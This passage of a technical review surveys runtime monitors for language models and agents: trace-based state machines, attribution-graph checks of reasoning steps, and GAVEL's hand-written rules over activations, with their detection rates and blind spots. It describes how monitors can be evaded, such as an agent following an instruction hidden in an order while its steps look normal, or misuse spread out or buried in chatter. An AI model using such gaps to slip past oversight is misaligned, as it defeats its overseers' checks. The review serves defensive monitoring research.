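PoLLMgraph achieved good results with only 82 labelled answers. Its AUROC fell to about 0.7 when Zhu and colleagues tested it on categories of question that were not in its training data. Some of its mistakes suggest that it partly responds to odd phrasing. It flagged correct answers about eating watermelon seeds and Napoleon's height, which Zhu and colleagues attributed to unusual word combinations, and it failed to flag the false claim that Barack Obama was born in Kenya.

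Wei, Wu and Sun (2025), in *ReGA*, argue that a language model's hidden states vary in too many ways for one small machine to cover every purpose, so they build one only for detecting harm. They collect safe and harmful texts, find the few main directions in which a middle layer's activations vary across them, and build a Markov chain from those directions alone. The AUROC for telling harmful from harmless was 0.975 for prompts and 0.985 for whole conversations. These are excellent scores for a filter, but the method relies on labelled examples of harm, and the scores measure how well it detects harm rather than departures from the model's usual reasoning.

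It is also unclear how much hidden states add once a monitor makes full use of the output. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, Li, Ma and Wang (2026) combined the output-side information available when a model answers into one strong detector. Adding hidden states raised the AUROC for detecting errors by about 0.004 on open-ended questions and 0.039 on multiple-choice questions. Earlier comparisons used weaker output-side detectors, which made hidden states look more useful. However, this finding applies to errors, and a model that reaches its usual answer by an unusual route may show no sign of it in the output. Nobody has measured how well extracted state machines would detect such cases.

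A state machine used to flag unusual reasoning would need states that correspond to steps of reasoning. *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States* (2026) takes a step toward finding such states. It splits a model's written reasoning into sentences, records the activations at the end of each one, and tests whether a small number of persistent regimes can predict how the activations develop. It studies how models reason and doesn't include a monitor.

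### Machines built from actions

An agent is a language model that carries out a task in many steps by calling tools, such as a file search or a customer database query. A trace is the record of those steps. Many companies can't see the internals of the models they use, but they can still monitor traces. For this reason, *TraceAegis* (2025), a detector of abnormal agent runs, collects tool calls at the network gateway.

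In *Automata from Agent Traces*, Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026) turn traces into small finite-state machines. They first map each step to an activity, such as the name of the tool the agent called. For SWE-agent, which fixes reported software bugs, they sort 175 different commands into seven categories, including "search", "edit" and "execute".

Suppose there are three traces:

- A: user, search, edit, search, execute
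- B: user, search, edit, execute
- C: user, search, edit, search, edit, execute

The software first arranges the traces in a prefix tree, where they share a branch until they differ. All three begin with "user", "search", "edit". B then branches off to "execute", while A and C continue to "search" and then separate. The tree has nine nodes, including the starting point. It can replay only these three traces and their beginnings.

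Next, the software merges all nodes reached by the same activity. The two "search" nodes become one state, and so do the two "edit" nodes and the three "execute" nodes. This leaves five states, one for each of the four activities and one for the start. Finally, the software drops any transition that occurred only once, unless it is the only way out of a state.

| Transition | Times seen | Kept |
|---|---|---|
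| start → user | 3 | yes |
| user → search | 3 | yes |
| search → edit | 4 | yes |
| edit → search | 2 | yes |
| edit → execute | 2 | yes |
| search → execute | 1 | no |

Without the last transition, the machine can replay only four of trace A's five steps, which gives A a replay fitness of 0.8. Merging, by contrast, lets the machine accept traces that were not used to build it. An agent could alternate between "search" and "edit" fifty times without triggering a coverage alarm, because the machine's state records only the last activity.

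To measure how surprising a trace is, Cho and colleagues estimate the probability of each activity a in each state q and average the surprise over the trace's T steps:

$$p(a\mid q)=\frac{C(q,a)+1}{N(q)+k},\qquad \text{average surprise}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\log_2\frac{1}{p(a_i\mid q_i)}$$

C(q, a) is the number of times a followed q, N(q) is the number of times any activity followed q, and k is the number of activities, here four. Adding 1 to each count keeps unseen transitions from having a probability of zero. The average is called the cross-entropy and is measured in bits. After "edit", "execute" has a probability of (2 + 1)/(4 + 4) = 0.375, or 1.4 bits of surprise. A second "edit" in a row has a probability of 1/8, or 3 bits. With all the transitions in the table counted, trace B has a cross-entropy of 0.97 bits, and the same trace with a doubled "edit" has 1.38 bits.

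Cho and colleagues built state machines for twelve public datasets of agent traces. The machines had 7 to 43 states and on average replayed at least 99.7% of the steps in new traces. Their small size is weak evidence about the agents, because the method always produces one more state than the number of activities the engineers chose to distinguish. The high replay rate is more informative, because the machines also rejected every random trace and at least 99.9% of real traces with their steps shuffled, so they capture rules about which steps can follow which.

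Smaller changes were harder to detect. When Cho and colleagues inserted a random activity into a trace, the machines detected it at least 90% of the time. When they deleted one, the machines detected the change at least 97% of the time for software agents but only 61% of the time for a telecom customer-service agent, so a skipped step, such as an identity check, could go unflagged.

### Unusual runs and failing runs

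Most of the paper's results concern failure, which is easier to label than unusual conduct. Replay fitness predicted failure no better than chance, with an AUROC of about 0.5. One likely reason is that Cho and colleagues built the machines from both successful and failing runs, so a common way of failing counts as normal. The cross-entropy of the transitions did no better for SWE-agent, with an AUROC of 0.452, but it reached 0.719 on a similar dataset of coding runs.

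The best result, an AUROC of 0.941 for the telecom agent, came from a classifier trained on runs labelled as successes or failures. It uses several measures of surprise along with facts about each state, such as how often the agent visited it, how long the messages were and how many errors occurred. On the other labelled datasets, the AUROC was between 0.703 and 0.903. These classifiers are known-fault alarms that use the state machine to organise their evidence.

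Cho and colleagues also tested simple monitors that stop a SWE-agent run when it loops too much. The table shows their results on 400 test runs, of which 337 failed. Run counts are calculated from the published percentages.

| Monitor | Failing runs flagged | Successful runs flagged | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag every run | 337 of 337 | 63 of 63 | 84.3% | 100% |
| Two rules combined | 322 of 337 | 53 of 63 | 85.9% | 95.5% |
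| Loop measure above 0.750 | 287 of 337 | 45 of 63 | 86.4% | 85.2% |
| Loop measure above 0.917 | 131 of 337 | 6 of 63 | 95.6% | 38.9% |
| Loop measure above 0.957 | 38 of 337 | 0 of 63 | 100% | 11.3% |

A precision of 86.4% with a recall of 85.2% is less impressive than it sounds, because 84.3% of the runs failed and a monitor that flagged runs at random would therefore have a precision of about 84.3%. Lift is a monitor's precision divided by that share. For the two-rule monitor it is 85.9/84.3, or 1.02, so its alarms were only 2% more likely to be right than random ones. Even a perfect monitor could not exceed a lift of 1.19 on these runs, but the column for successful runs confirms that the two-rule monitor discriminates poorly, since it would have stopped 53 of the 63 runs that were going to succeed. If the agent rarely failed, most of the monitor's alarms would be false.

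The strictest threshold is more useful. It raised no false alarms, although with only 63 successful runs the actual rate could be almost 5%. It caught only 38 failures because many failing runs don't look unusual. Cho and colleagues sorted the failures into two groups. The first group, 44% of the failures, were long runs stuck in a loop. The other 56% were short, and nearly all of them ended with the agent submitting its work, as a successful run would. Looping isn't always a bad sign, since agents that browse websites looped more in successful runs than in failing ones.

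*PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) learns the categories of steps, so engineers don't have to choose them. It merges states that carry a similar risk of failure, and the resulting state machines had between 5 and 32 states on average. A neural network that reads the same categories issues the warnings, and engineers can use the state machine to trace what led to them. At thresholds meant to flag 10% of successful runs, the network caught 56.1% to 93.0% of failing runs, depending on the benchmark.

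One of their experiments comes closer to detecting a departure. They used the state machine to check 359 runs of a retail customer-service agent against five rules for how the agent should use its tools. Of the 265 runs that the benchmark had scored as successful, 21 broke at least one rule. A monitor trained only on outcomes would learn to treat those 21 runs as good. The state machine helped to find them, but someone had to write the rules beforehand, and the rules concern the agent's actions rather than its reasoning.

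### One machine for four models

Cho and colleagues built state machines from the traces of four language models (GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) that had carried out a set of customer-service tasks with the same tools. A single machine built from all the traces replayed each model's runs with a fitness of 1.000, which isn't very surprising because every model had contributed traces to it. The stronger evidence is that machines built from one model's traces replayed the other models' runs with an average fitness of 0.962 for the airline tasks, 0.972 for retail and 0.990 for telecom.

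Cho and colleagues conclude that the structure of the traces depends more on the tools, tasks and prompts than on the model. That makes sense, because the software around the model fixes many of the transitions. For example, a tool's reply has to follow a tool call, and the customer speaks after the agent. The models still differed in how often they took each permitted step, and this affected failure prediction. Classifiers had an average AUROC of 0.877 on the model they were trained on and 0.786 on the others.

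This is a serious limitation for a monitor of reasoning. If a company replaced one of these models with another, 96% to 99% of the steps would still match the old machine, even though a different network produced them. A change of reasoning within a single model could be even harder to detect. Suppose a customer-service agent normally looks up an order, checks it against the refund policy and issues a refund. If it follows the same steps in the same sequence but grants the refund because of an instruction hidden in the order, the machine raises no alarm and the cross-entropy doesn't change.

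The machine would do better if the hidden note made the agent do something unusual, such as exporting the customer database. That transition would be missing from the table, so the monitor could block the action before it did any damage. Replaying a SWE-agent trace takes about 0.006 milliseconds, so the check would add almost no delay. Companies that mainly worry about what their agents do have good reason to use such a check. To catch the refund, they would have to monitor the model's hidden states, or at least the reasoning it writes before it acts.

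## Graphs of a model's computation as a check on reasoning steps

Many language models reason in written steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A monitor can read those steps and can also examine the computation that produced them. An attribution graph maps that computation for one output token. Its nodes are the input tokens, the readable features that were active inside the model, and the most likely next tokens. Each edge is an estimate of how strongly one node affected a later one.

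### Building a graph

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) sets out the method that the studies below build on. A language model alternates between attention heads, which move information between tokens, and blocks of neurons called multilayer perceptrons (MLPs). Many of these neurons respond to several unrelated things, so a graph of neurons would be hard to read. The method therefore replaces the MLPs with transcoders. Like a sparse autoencoder, a transcoder has only a few features active at a time, but it uses them to predict an MLP's output from its input.

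They also freeze the attention pattern, meaning how much each token draws on each earlier one, at the values it had for the prompt. After that, the input to every feature is a plain sum of contributions from earlier nodes:

$$A_{s\to t}=a_s\,w_{s\to t},\qquad h_t=\sum_s A_{s\to t}$$

Here $a_s$ is the activation of the earlier node s, $w_{s\to t}$ is the weight connecting it to feature t, and $h_t$ is the total input to t. Feature t becomes active if $h_t$ is high enough. Each contribution $A_{s\to t}$ is an edge. A short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the last step is to prune the nodes and edges that barely affect the output.

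The table shows a heavily simplified version of a graph that Ameisen and colleagues made of Claude 3.5 Haiku adding 36 and 59.

| Node | Incoming edges from |
|---|---|
| "ends in 6" | token 36 |
| "about 30" | token 36 |
| "ends in 9" | token 59 |
| "about 59" | token 59 |
| "6 + 9" | "ends in 6", "ends in 9" |
| "sum ends in 5" | "6 + 9" |
| "sum is about 92" | "about 30", "about 59" |
| output 95 | "sum ends in 5", "sum is about 92" |

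The model works out the last digit and the rough size of the answer separately, then combines them. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the "ends in 6" feature, the model's answer changed to 98, so the model does use the last-digit path.

Transcoders only approximate the MLPs they replace. Even with 30 million features, the one for Claude 3.5 Haiku had a reconstruction error of 21.7%. When transcoders replaced all the MLPs in a smaller model, the most likely next token matched the original model's on only half of the test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues correct for this with error nodes, which add the difference between the transcoder's output and the MLP's. The model's output then matches the original exactly, but an error node has no readable meaning and no incoming edges, so the graph can't show what produced it.

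In one example, a user uses scrambled spelling to ask for malware, and the model refuses. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words are error nodes, so the graph can't show what led to the refusal. This problem would be common in monitoring, because transcoders are trained on ordinary text and tend to fit unusual inputs worst. A sudden rise in the influence of error nodes might justify an alarm, though it wouldn't explain what had changed.

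Freezing attention also means that the graph shows which information moved between tokens but not why. For a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traced the answer "B" back to the letter B in the question but didn't show how the model had picked out 1945 as the right year. If the model had chosen B for some new reason, the graph might have looked much the same.

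### From a graph to a verdict

Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, turned these graphs into an automatic check. They trained a transcoder for each MLP in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open model from Meta, with 131,072 features per layer and at most 128 active at a time. For each reasoning step, they build a graph at the step's last token and keep the nodes and edges that account for about 80% of the influence on the output. They then reduce the graph to a fixed list of measurements:

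- the number of active features, the number of feature nodes and error nodes left after pruning, the probability of the likeliest next token, and the entropy of the output (how spread out the probabilities are)
- the average influence of the nodes, the influence of the error nodes, the mean, maximum and spread of the feature activations, and the number of active features in each layer
- the number of edges and their weights, the density, the number of disconnected pieces, the average path length, the shortest path from an input token to the output, and two measures of whether a few nodes act as hubs

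A graph's density is its number of edges divided by the number of possible edges. The graph for 36 + 59 has 10 nodes and 11 edges, so its density is 11/(10 × 9), or 0.12. Its shortest path from input to output has three edges and passes through the node for rough size.

A gradient boosting classifier, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, uses the measurements to predict whether the step is wrong. The measurements don't include what the features represent. If the model had activated "6 + 8" instead of "6 + 9" and answered 94, the graph could have had the same shape, and the classifier could have detected only a difference in activation strengths or output probabilities.

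### How well it finds wrong steps

Zhao and colleagues used three tasks: evaluating logical expressions such as "(True or False) and True", evaluating arithmetic expressions, and solving school-level word problems from GSM8K. A larger model, Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, judged each step, given the correct final answer. For the logic and arithmetic tasks, a program also checked whether the expression still had the right value after each step, and the researchers kept only the steps on which both methods agreed. They discarded all steps after the first mistake in a solution, because it's unclear whether a valid calculation with a wrong number counts as correct.

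The labels are fairly reliable but contain some errors. On a sample of about 700 steps from the artificial tasks, the judge agreed with people 84.1% of the time, and people agreed with each other 87.3% of the time. The labels for the word problems had no second check by a program.

The table compares the graph classifier with the best baseline that used only output probabilities and the best one that used hidden states.

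| Task | Wrong steps | AUROC, output probabilities | AUROC, hidden states | AUROC, graphs | False alarm rate when graphs catch 95% of wrong steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 0.2% of 126,624 | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.76 | 79% |
| Arithmetic | 1.2% of 155,434 | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.92 | 37% |
| Word problems | 6.6% of 8,737 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 80% |

The graph classifier beat every baseline on every task, and by a large margin on arithmetic. Its results also held when Zhao and colleagues tested expressions with 5, 7 and 10 operators separately, so it wasn't just picking out the harder problems.

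Still, the baselines were weak. Two classifiers trained directly on hidden states reached 0.54 on arithmetic, barely better than guessing. Zhao and colleagues also tested each output-probability score separately, while their graph classifier could combine the top token's probability and the entropy with its other features. Li, Ma and Wang found that hidden states add little to a strong output-side detector, which is a reason for caution about this comparison.

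The shape of the graph also contributed less than the influence and activation strength of its features. Removing the measurements of edges, paths and hubs lowered the AUROC on arithmetic from 0.925 to 0.909, while removing the measurements of influence and activation strength lowered it to 0.883. A good part of the signal therefore comes from which layers are active and how strongly, and a method that doesn't trace edges might capture some of it with less computation.

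Even on arithmetic, the monitor would raise many false alarms. Out of 10,000 steps, about 120 would be wrong. To catch 114 of them (95%), the monitor would also flag about 3,660 correct steps, so only 3% of its alarms would be right. A stricter threshold would raise that share but miss more errors. On word problems, catching 95% of the errors means also flagging four-fifths of the correct steps.

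### A different signature for each task

Zhao and colleagues then trained the classifier on one task and tested it on the others. The table gives the AUROC.

| Trained on | Tested on logic | Tested on arithmetic | Tested on word problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.44 |
| Arithmetic | 0.62 | 0.92 | 0.57 |
| Word problems | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| All three | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.71 |
| Best baseline, output probabilities | 0.59 | 0.76 | 0.63 |

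Of the six transfers to a new task, only the one from arithmetic to logic beat the best baseline. Two scored below 0.5, meaning the classifier ranked wrong steps as slightly less suspicious than correct ones. Even arithmetic and word problems, which both consist largely of sums, had little in common.

A classifier trained on all three tasks together worked about as well on arithmetic and word problems as one trained only on the task being tested, but not on logic. An engineer could therefore use one classifier for several tasks, given labelled errors from each. But a general-purpose chat model handles far more kinds of task than anyone could label, and on a new kind the classifier's results might be misleading.

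### Changing a feature to correct an answer

A classifier can predict errors from measurements unrelated to their cause. To look for a causal link, Zhao and colleagues changed individual features and let the model continue. In the first case, the model had to evaluate 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7). It correctly added 5 and 9 to get 14, but then multiplied 14 by 7 before adding 7. The classifier flagged that step, and the graph contained a very active last-layer feature associated with multiplication. When the researchers set that feature to zero, the model added 7 first and reached the right answer, 147.

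In the second case, the model incorrectly evaluated −(5 + (4 × 9)) as −42. When Zhao and colleagues strengthened a multiplication feature just before the mistake, the model multiplied 41 by −1 and got the correct answer, −41.

Both experiments show that the features affect what the model does next. The experiments are weaker evidence that the classifier detects the causes of errors, because suppressing a multiplication feature would probably make the model less likely to multiply whether or not that feature had caused the mistake. Zhao and colleagues also chose the two cases and features by hand, and they give no success rate over a larger set of errors. They describe the first intervention as a proof of concept.

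Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails*, ran a larger test on models that answer questions from retrieved documents. In Llama-3 8B, the graphs for correct answers had longer paths and more connections, while those for wrong answers depended more on a few hubs. Wrong answers also drew too little on the question in the early layers. Guo and colleagues then strengthened attention to the question and weakened early attention to the documents. Accuracy on 667 questions rose from 56.5% to 61.6%, or about 34 more correct answers, which suggests that the weakness found in the graphs was real. But they applied the change to every question, so the experiment doesn't show that a monitor could identify when to intervene.

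### Other models and tasks

Guo and colleagues also trained a detector on their graphs. Across three sets of questions, it was on average 11.53% more accurate than asking the model whether its own answer was right. Half of the test answers were wrong by design, so the result doesn't show how many false alarms the detector would raise in ordinary use.

*CodeCircuit* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applied the original method to lines of code written by Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model. The method detected wrong lines with an AUROC of 0.80 in Python, 0.72 in C++ and 0.68 in Java, while no baseline exceeded 0.59. Transfer was again poor, as a classifier trained on one programming language scored between 0.53 and 0.62 on the others, although the tasks were the same.

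Those results may partly reflect each line's position in its program. GPT-4o labelled the lines for He and colleagues, who told it that once a line broke the requirements, all later lines counted as wrong too. Later lines were therefore more likely to be labelled wrong. The number of active features grows with the length of the text, so the classifier could have gained an advantage by detecting late lines. The AUROC rose from about 0.80 to nearly 0.92 as programs got longer, which fits this explanation, though He and colleagues attribute the rise to richer activations in longer programs. A baseline that used only the line number would help to settle the question. Zhao and colleagues' rule of discarding everything after the first mistake avoids this particular problem.

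### Wrong steps and unusual steps

As a runtime monitor, the graph classifier would raise alarms for known kinds of error, because it learns from labelled errors. It should flag a mistake that the model usually makes in the same way, even though nothing about the process is unusual. It also learns to pass steps where the model retrieves a correct answer from memory instead of calculating it, because those steps are labelled "correct".

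An engineer could also use these graphs to look for departures by measuring a set of reference steps and raising a coverage alarm when a new step falls outside their range. Zhao and colleagues didn't try this, but one of their plots suggests that it would catch errors poorly. When they compressed the measurements to two dimensions, the wrong steps formed a dense cluster inside the wider spread of correct ones, so most wrong steps wouldn't trigger the alarm, at least in those two dimensions. The monitor might still detect unusual reasoning, but testing this would require steps known to come from a different process, such as those produced when a backdoor is activated.

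The measurements would also have to reflect the difference. In the customer-service example, an agent grants a refund because of an instruction hidden in the order. A full attribution graph might contain a path from the hidden instruction to the decision. The listed measurements don't record where a path begins or what its features mean, so reducing the graph to a row of numbers could remove this evidence.

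### The cost of a graph for every step

Zhao and colleagues write that their method takes "orders of magnitude" more resources than the alternatives and is unsuitable for real-time use. They don't give a time per graph, but their settings give some idea of the work involved. The software they used needs one backward pass for each node it traces (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025, *circuit-tracer*). A backward pass runs through the model in reverse to calculate how earlier quantities affect a later one. Zhao and colleagues allowed up to 4,096 feature nodes and processed 16 at a time, so a full-sized graph takes at least 256 batches of backward passes, whereas generating a token takes one forward pass.

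Longer inputs make graphs more demanding to build because they activate more features. Hanna and colleagues recommend a graphics processor with at least 15 GB of memory for a model with 2 billion parameters and up to 40 GB for larger models, and they support models with up to 14 billion parameters. Building a graph also requires transcoders for the model. Zhao and colleagues trained theirs on 32 Nvidia H200 processors.

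These computing demands are manageable for research. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) built about 10,400 graphs of Gemma-2-2B on a single processor. A monitor running alongside a busy chat model would need a new graph for every step of every answer. He and colleagues suggest tracing only the critical points in a program or approximating the most demanding calculations, but leave both to future research. For now, the practical option is to build graphs only for steps already flagged by a monitor that uses less computation, or for investigating failures afterwards.

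A company with access only to the written reasoning could try the approach in *Diagnosing Multi-step Reasoning Failures in Black-box LLMs via Stepwise Confidence Attribution* (2026). The method turns the written steps into graphs and looks for structure that correct solutions share, since wrong solutions tend to diverge. This avoids the work of tracing the model's internals, but it would miss a change in the computation that doesn't alter the text.

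Someone also has to interpret the alarms. Even after pruning, an attribution graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. *ADAG* (2026) describes a system that groups related features and has a language model explain what each group does, which could make this faster. Zhao and colleagues propose applying rules to the meanings of the features, such as checking whether a feature for addition is active when the input contains numbers to add. Such rules could distinguish "6 + 8" from "6 + 9", which the current measurements can't do.

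## Hand-written rules over detected activations

Zhao and colleagues suggested checking reasoning steps with rules about what the active features mean. A monitor called GAVEL (Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2026) already applies similar rules, but people write them, and only the elements they refer to are detected in the model's activations. *GAVEL* takes the idea from computer security, where companies share readable rules for recognising attacks.

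Nine rules detect nine kinds of misuse from combinations of 23 "cognitive elements", such as threatening someone, posing as a human, telling the user to click a link, or discussing taxes. The rule for tax scams, for example, is "threatening and taxation".

### Detecting the elements

GPT-4.1 wrote about 300 short texts to illustrate each element. When Rozenfeld and colleagues ran these texts through the monitored model, the activations often matched the element poorly. They got better results by telling the monitored model to think about the element, for example making threats, while revising each text. They recorded the outputs of the attention heads in the middle and later layers as the model wrote its revision.

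A small neural network learns from these recordings to estimate the probability that each element is present. It reads five tokens at a time and can detect several elements at once, although each training text illustrates only one. When an element's probability passes a threshold, the monitor marks the element as present, and in most of the experiments the mark stayed for the rest of the conversation. A rule can combine the marks with "and", "or" and "not", though none of the nine rules uses "not".

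For a graded score, Rozenfeld and colleagues take the geometric mean of the probabilities of the k elements that a rule requires:

$$S=\Big(\prod_{i=1}^{k}P(c_i)\Big)^{1/k}$$

One missing element keeps the score low. If the probability is 0.9 for taxation but 0.01 for threatening, the score is about 0.09, whereas an ordinary average would be 0.46.

### A romance scam

The rule for romance scams has three conditions:

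$$\text{emotional}\ \wedge\ (\text{trust}\vee\text{human})\ \wedge\ (\text{instruction}\vee\text{payment})$$

For the rule to match, the model has to use emotional or flattering language. It also has to build false trust or pose as a human, and either give the user an instruction or mention a means of payment. Seven elements count as instructions: buy, click, install, go somewhere, grant access, provide information and send something.

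Suppose a scammer uses a language model to write to a lonely man.

| Message | What the model writes | New elements | Conditions met so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Compliments on his photos | emotional | 1 of 3 |
| 2 | Memories of a childhood on a farm | human | 2 of 3 |
| 3 | A question about his job | none | 2 of 3 |
| 4 | A request to buy a gift card and send the code | buy, send, payment | 3 of 3 |

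The monitor raises a known-fault alarm at the fourth message. It can show the operator which rule matched and which words triggered each element, so the operator can quickly check whether the alarm makes sense.

The same rule would match some harmless conversations. A companion chatbot might play a human character, comfort a user after a bad day and suggest a walk in the park. That conversation contains a human persona, emotional language and an instruction to go somewhere. The rule doesn't record the order of the elements or whether they are related. Rozenfeld and colleagues mention the option of a shorter window, but a patient scammer could then spread the elements out.

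### Detection and false alarms

The nine categories are romance scams, tax scams, online shopping scams, phishing, attacks on databases, racism, anti-LGBTQ content, election propaganda and conversations that reinforce delusions. For each category, Rozenfeld and colleagues tested 100 misuse conversations and 500 harmless ones on related topics. They also tested ordinary conversations from two public collections, UltraChat and DialogSum.

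The table shows results for the 7-billion-parameter model Mistral-7B, averaged over the nine categories. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of misuse caught and the share of harmless conversations passed.

| Monitor | AUROC | Balanced accuracy | False alarms, related topics | False alarms, UltraChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAVEL | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.4% | 8.8% |
| Classifier trained on whole categories | 0.97 | 0.92 | 7% | 3% |
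| OpenAI's moderation tool | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0% | 0% |
| CAST (one direction in activation space) | 0.68 | 0.59 | 60% | 2% |
| Google's Perspective | 0.53 | 0.55 | 2% | 5% |

Llama Guard 4, a moderation model from Meta that reads only text, came closer, with a balanced accuracy of 0.93 and a false alarm rate of 3% on related topics. The general-purpose tools were at a disadvantage because they were not designed to recognise tax scams or election propaganda. The fairest comparison is with the classifier in the second row, which also reads activations and was trained on 1,000 misuse conversations per category. GAVEL ranked conversations only slightly better than this classifier but raised far fewer false alarms on related topics. For phishing, the classifier flagged 35% of the harmless conversations, while GAVEL flagged practically none.

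On UltraChat, GAVEL instead has almost three times as many false alarms as the classifier. This may be because four of the nine rules include the element "create content", and UltraChat contains many requests to write something. The phishing rule matches whenever the model creates content and personal information is present, so an ordinary job application with a home address could trigger it.

A false alarm rate of 8.8% would be a serious problem in a general chat service. If one conversation in 1,000 involved misuse, about 99% of the alarms would be false. On DialogSum, which consists of everyday dialogues, the rate was 0.8%, but even at that rate about nine alarms in ten would be false. For online shopping scams, the false alarm rate on related conversations is 0%, 4% and 14% in three of the paper's tables, perhaps because the thresholds differed.

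The monitor added 0.21 milliseconds to the 31.8 that Mistral-7B needed per token, about 0.7%, so unlike attribution graphs it can run on every answer. The same example texts and rules worked with Llama 3 8B, Qwen3 8B and the 4-billion-parameter Gemma, although each model needs its own recordings and detector. In Spanish and Mandarin, detection rates for four categories were between 86% and 98%, even though all the example texts were in English.

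### Activations or text?

A monitor could also look for the same elements in the text, without reading activations. Rozenfeld and colleagues tried this with GPT-4 as a judge. GPT-4 caught 92% of straightforward misuse with 0.1% false alarms when it received no rules, and 94% with 5.7% false alarms when it received them. GAVEL caught 94% with 1% false alarms.

Most of GPT-4's extra false alarms came in the election propaganda category, where the rule is "create content and electoral politics". GPT-4 flagged 30% of the harmless election conversations when given the rules and none without them. Taken literally, this rule covers any neutral article about an election. GAVEL's low rate in this category (1%) therefore probably depends on what its detector has learned to treat as "creating content", which readers can't learn from the rule itself.

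When attackers buried the misuse in harmless chatter, GPT-4's average detection rate fell to 23%, while GAVEL's stayed at 94%. Rozenfeld and colleagues attribute GAVEL's advantage to monitoring the model's internal states. But part of it comes from the design of the rules, since chatter can't remove an element that the monitor has already marked as present. A text-based monitor that kept the same record of detected elements might resist the attack too.

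Other evidence on this question is mixed. *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* (2026) cites recent studies in which activations gave no consistent improvement over text alone. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) compares detectors on reworded harmful prompts, with thresholds set so that each flags about 4.5% of harmless prompts. A probe on activations caught 31%, a text classifier caught 33%, and the models themselves refused 32%. The probe was clearly better on prompts that framed the request misleadingly, but it needed 2,000 labelled examples of each class.

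GPT-4.1 wrote the test conversations, so the monitored model was apparently processing another model's misuse rather than committing its own. The results show that its activations reveal what a conversation is about, but not whether they would reveal why the model had decided to run a scam, which a monitor of its reasoning would need to detect.

### Chaining rules over features

*ActivationReasoning* (Helff, Härle and colleagues, 2025) also lets users write the rules, but the concepts in those rules are built from sparse autoencoder features. A concept can correspond to one feature, a weighted group of features or a small decision tree over them. If the features for "bridge", "San Francisco" and "USA" are active, the software can use one rule to infer "Golden Gate Bridge", then use that conclusion as a condition in a second rule. It keeps applying the rules until nothing new follows.

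On BeaverTails, a collection of conversations labelled with 14 kinds of harm, the version with decision trees reached a balanced accuracy of 83.0%, compared with 57.9% for a single autoencoder feature per kind of harm. The logic contributed little to this improvement because the rules for this test had only one step, such as "terrorism implies unsafe". The gain came mainly from better concept detectors, which had learned from about 3,700 training examples. The trees helped less where the autoencoder had no suitable feature, and accuracy for misinformation was only 62.0%.

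Software could in principle chain the rules to work out what follows from the active concepts, and raise an alarm when the model's answer is different. Helff and colleagues instead use the conclusion to steer the model towards the right answer. An alarm would mean that the model had broken the user's rules, which may not be the rules it normally follows.

### Written rules and extracted rules

Hand-written rules have practical advantages over extracted ones. A rule about threats and taxes is much easier to audit than Prophecy's learned rule about neuron 139,445 in CLIP. A company can change a rule in minutes without retraining the model or the detector, if the detector already covers the necessary elements. It can also share rules and example texts with users of other models. Since people choose the conditions, a written rule can't arise from a chance pattern in the activations.

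However, a person can read only the rule. Each element relies on a neural network or a set of autoencoder features, which can be wrong in ways that the element's name doesn't show.

The larger limitation is that hand-written rules flag only faults that people already know about. Rozenfeld and colleagues provide a tool that drafts new rules and example texts, but someone still has to describe the problem. On outside datasets, the drafted rules caught 76% of phishing conversations and 91% to 98% in three other categories. Rozenfeld and colleagues do not report false alarm rates for that test.

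An alarm from such a rule also doesn't mean that the model has departed from its usual reasoning. If criminals trained a model specifically for romance scams, GAVEL would raise an alarm in nearly every conversation, although the model was working as it always does. GAVEL would also miss some real departures. If an ordinary chat model switched to answering sums from memory, for example, no rule would match. Rozenfeld and colleagues count it as an advantage that GAVEL doesn't need normal conversations to train its detector, but this is a drawback for detecting departures because the monitor has no baseline of normal behavior.

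### Could normal combinations describe the usual?

Engineers could also record which of these elements occur together in ordinary conversations and raise a coverage alarm when a new combination appears. This would be the stored-pattern monitor from 2018 with named elements in place of neurons, so the alarm could show which combination was new, such as flattery and tax advice.

The 23 elements have about 8.4 million possible combinations, and any reference data would lack many of the harmless ones. GAVEL's elements are also poorly suited to describing normal behaviour, because Rozenfeld and colleagues chose them to describe misuse. A conversation about long division might contain none of them, whatever method the model used. A useful set would need elements for ordinary work, such as adding numbers, recalling a fact or following an instruction found in a document. *What are They Thinking?*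 (2026) tracks four carefully defined concepts across several language models, but warns that the results may not extend to all concepts.

No published monitor for language models appears to store normal combinations of named elements. The closest methods, such as the one in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026), learn what is typical from safe examples without naming any elements.

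Researchers have tried something close to it with image classifiers. *Concept-based Explanations for Out-Of-Distribution Detectors* (2022) compares an image's concept scores with the average for its predicted class. *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)* (Hu, Gopinath and colleagues, 2025) uses 18 named concepts and records which usually outrank others in each class. In pictures of trucks, for example, "metallic" should outrank "ears". The monitor also needs examples of errors, and flags an image if its rankings are more like those of the errors than the usual ones. The paper reports that it caught 16% of misclassified images overall, with about 5% false alarms. The same table reports at least 50% for each of the ten classes, which can't average to 16%, so neither detection figure is safe to rely on.

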